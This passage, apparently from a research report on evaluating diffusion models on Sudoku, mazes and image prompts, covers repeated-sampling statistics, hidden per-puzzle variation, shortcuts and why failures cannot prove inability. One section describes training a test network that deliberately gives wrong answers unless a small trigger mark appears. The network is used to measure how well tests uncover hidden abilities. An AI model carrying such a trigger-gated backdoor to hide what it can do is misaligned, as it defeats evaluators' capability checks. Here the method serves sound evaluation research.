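Drozdova ran two samplers on the same Sudoku network, with pass rates of about 13% and 0.03%. At 13%, 20 draws have about a 94% chance of including a valid grid. At 0.03%, the chance is 0.6%, and raising it to 94% would take about 9,300 draws. The formula fits this case well because the network generated grids without clues, so every draw had the same chance of being valid.

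It usually overstates success when the draws are attempts at particular puzzles, because some puzzles are much harder than others.

| Model and task | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, by the formula | At least one success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Bhatnagar's prompts | 41.2% | 16 | over 99.9% | 75.6% |
| Ordinary diffusion model of Skierś and colleagues, mazes | 19.0% | 5 | 65% | 22.8% |
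| DDPM, extreme Sudoku, Drozdova and colleagues | 5% | 10 | 40% | 19% |
| Re-noising, extreme Sudoku, Drozdova and colleagues | 26% | 10 | 95% | 64% |

An average of 13% could mean that every puzzle has a 13% chance of being solved on each draw, or that half the puzzles have a 26% chance and the other half have none. In the second case, 20 draws would solve only about half of all the puzzles. The first pattern would suggest that the model can solve the puzzles but does so unreliably, and the second that it can solve only one group of them. The study should therefore draw many pictures for a subset of the puzzles and record the results for each puzzle separately.

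When every draw fails, the result sets an upper limit on the success rate. With 95% confidence, the rate is below roughly 3/N.

| Draws without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a 13% rate. More draws can reveal successes, as they did in Bhatnagar's experiment. The reward-trained model solved 20 prompts that the original model had missed in 128 tries each. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved ten of them. Most of the other ten asked for unusual colours in a particular arrangement, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. People checked only the images that the automatic judges had accepted, so the original model may have solved a few more.

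The ten remaining prompts are not evidence of a capability limitation, because the reward-trained model has the same architecture and uses the same computation per image. Repeated draws test only one set of trained weights, so even a thousand failures don't rule out that the same network would succeed with better training.

A very low success rate can also be evidence of ability if guessing would do far worse. In the earlier maze with 20 junctions, a random route is right about once in a million attempts. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 draws, luck is an unlikely explanation, because 10,000 random routes would include a correct one only about 1% of the time. Guessing does much better on other puzzles. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* also trained a diffusion model on pictures of symbols that obeyed an even-or-odd rule, which random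 symbols satisfy half the time. Half of the model's pictures passed, so it had learned nothing about the rule. The study should report the guessing rate for each puzzle and size.

### Reading mixed results

Probably no column of the prediction table will fit completely. A common mixed result is a repair that works only within the training range. For example, the topological term might raise the pass rate at sizes 8 and 16 but have no effect from 24 upwards. Liu and colleagues found a milder version with reward training, where the model still failed more than half the time on numbers missing from its training prompts.

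The networks trained on sizes up to 32 help explain such a result. If they also succeed at 24 and 32, the first networks had enough capacity but lacked the examples. If they still fail at 24 and the looping networks succeed there, the limit is computation. If only the networks with both changes succeed, the puzzle requires both.

Success within the training range may also rest on a shortcut. The study can test for this by including some mazes with unusual layouts, such as long corridors without branches. Ye and colleagues exposed the shortcut in their graph networks this way. A network that solves ordinary mazes of 16 moves but fails on a plain corridor of the same length hasn't learned to trace routes.

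Averaging over different kinds of puzzle can hide large differences between them. In Bhatnagar's study, the best of 16 images from the original model was 5.5 percentage points behind a single image from the reward-trained model overall. It was 37 points behind on the one-fifth of prompts that asked for one object to be left or right of another, and about 2 points ahead on the rest. The evaluation should therefore report results separately for routes, counts and loops.

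### Why failures cannot prove inability

A single success that luck and copying can't explain shows that a model has an ability. Failures only show that the objectives, samplers, data and budgets tested didn't produce a success, and an untried combination might. The published model that drew handwritten Sudoku grids looked incapable until Drozdova and colleagues changed its sampler.

A mathematical proof can establish inability, but only for the system it describes, such as the simplified transformer in Ye and colleagues' depth limit.

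An evaluator can still measure how strongly a failure suggests that a network lacks an ability, by running the whole set of tests on networks whose abilities are known. To build a network with a hidden ability, the evaluator trains it to solve the puzzles, then trains it to draw wrong answers unless a small mark appears in the corner of the input. The network still solves the puzzles when the mark is present, so it has the ability. The evaluator then measures how often the tests recover that ability without the mark.

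The evaluation can include a network that truly lacks the ability, one in which each output pixel depends only on pixels at most 8 away. With ten denoising steps, information can travel at most 80 pixels. If the first turn in a maze depends on a wall 200 pixels away, and both directions are equally likely, no training can make this network choose correctly more than half the time. A higher score would mean that the puzzles leak the answer, for example because correct first turns tend to point towards the goal.

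Suppose that, before any testing, an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. If the tests recover 90% of hidden abilities and the model fails them all, the chance that it has the ability drops to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If the tests recover only half of hidden abilities, the same failure leaves the chance at 33%.
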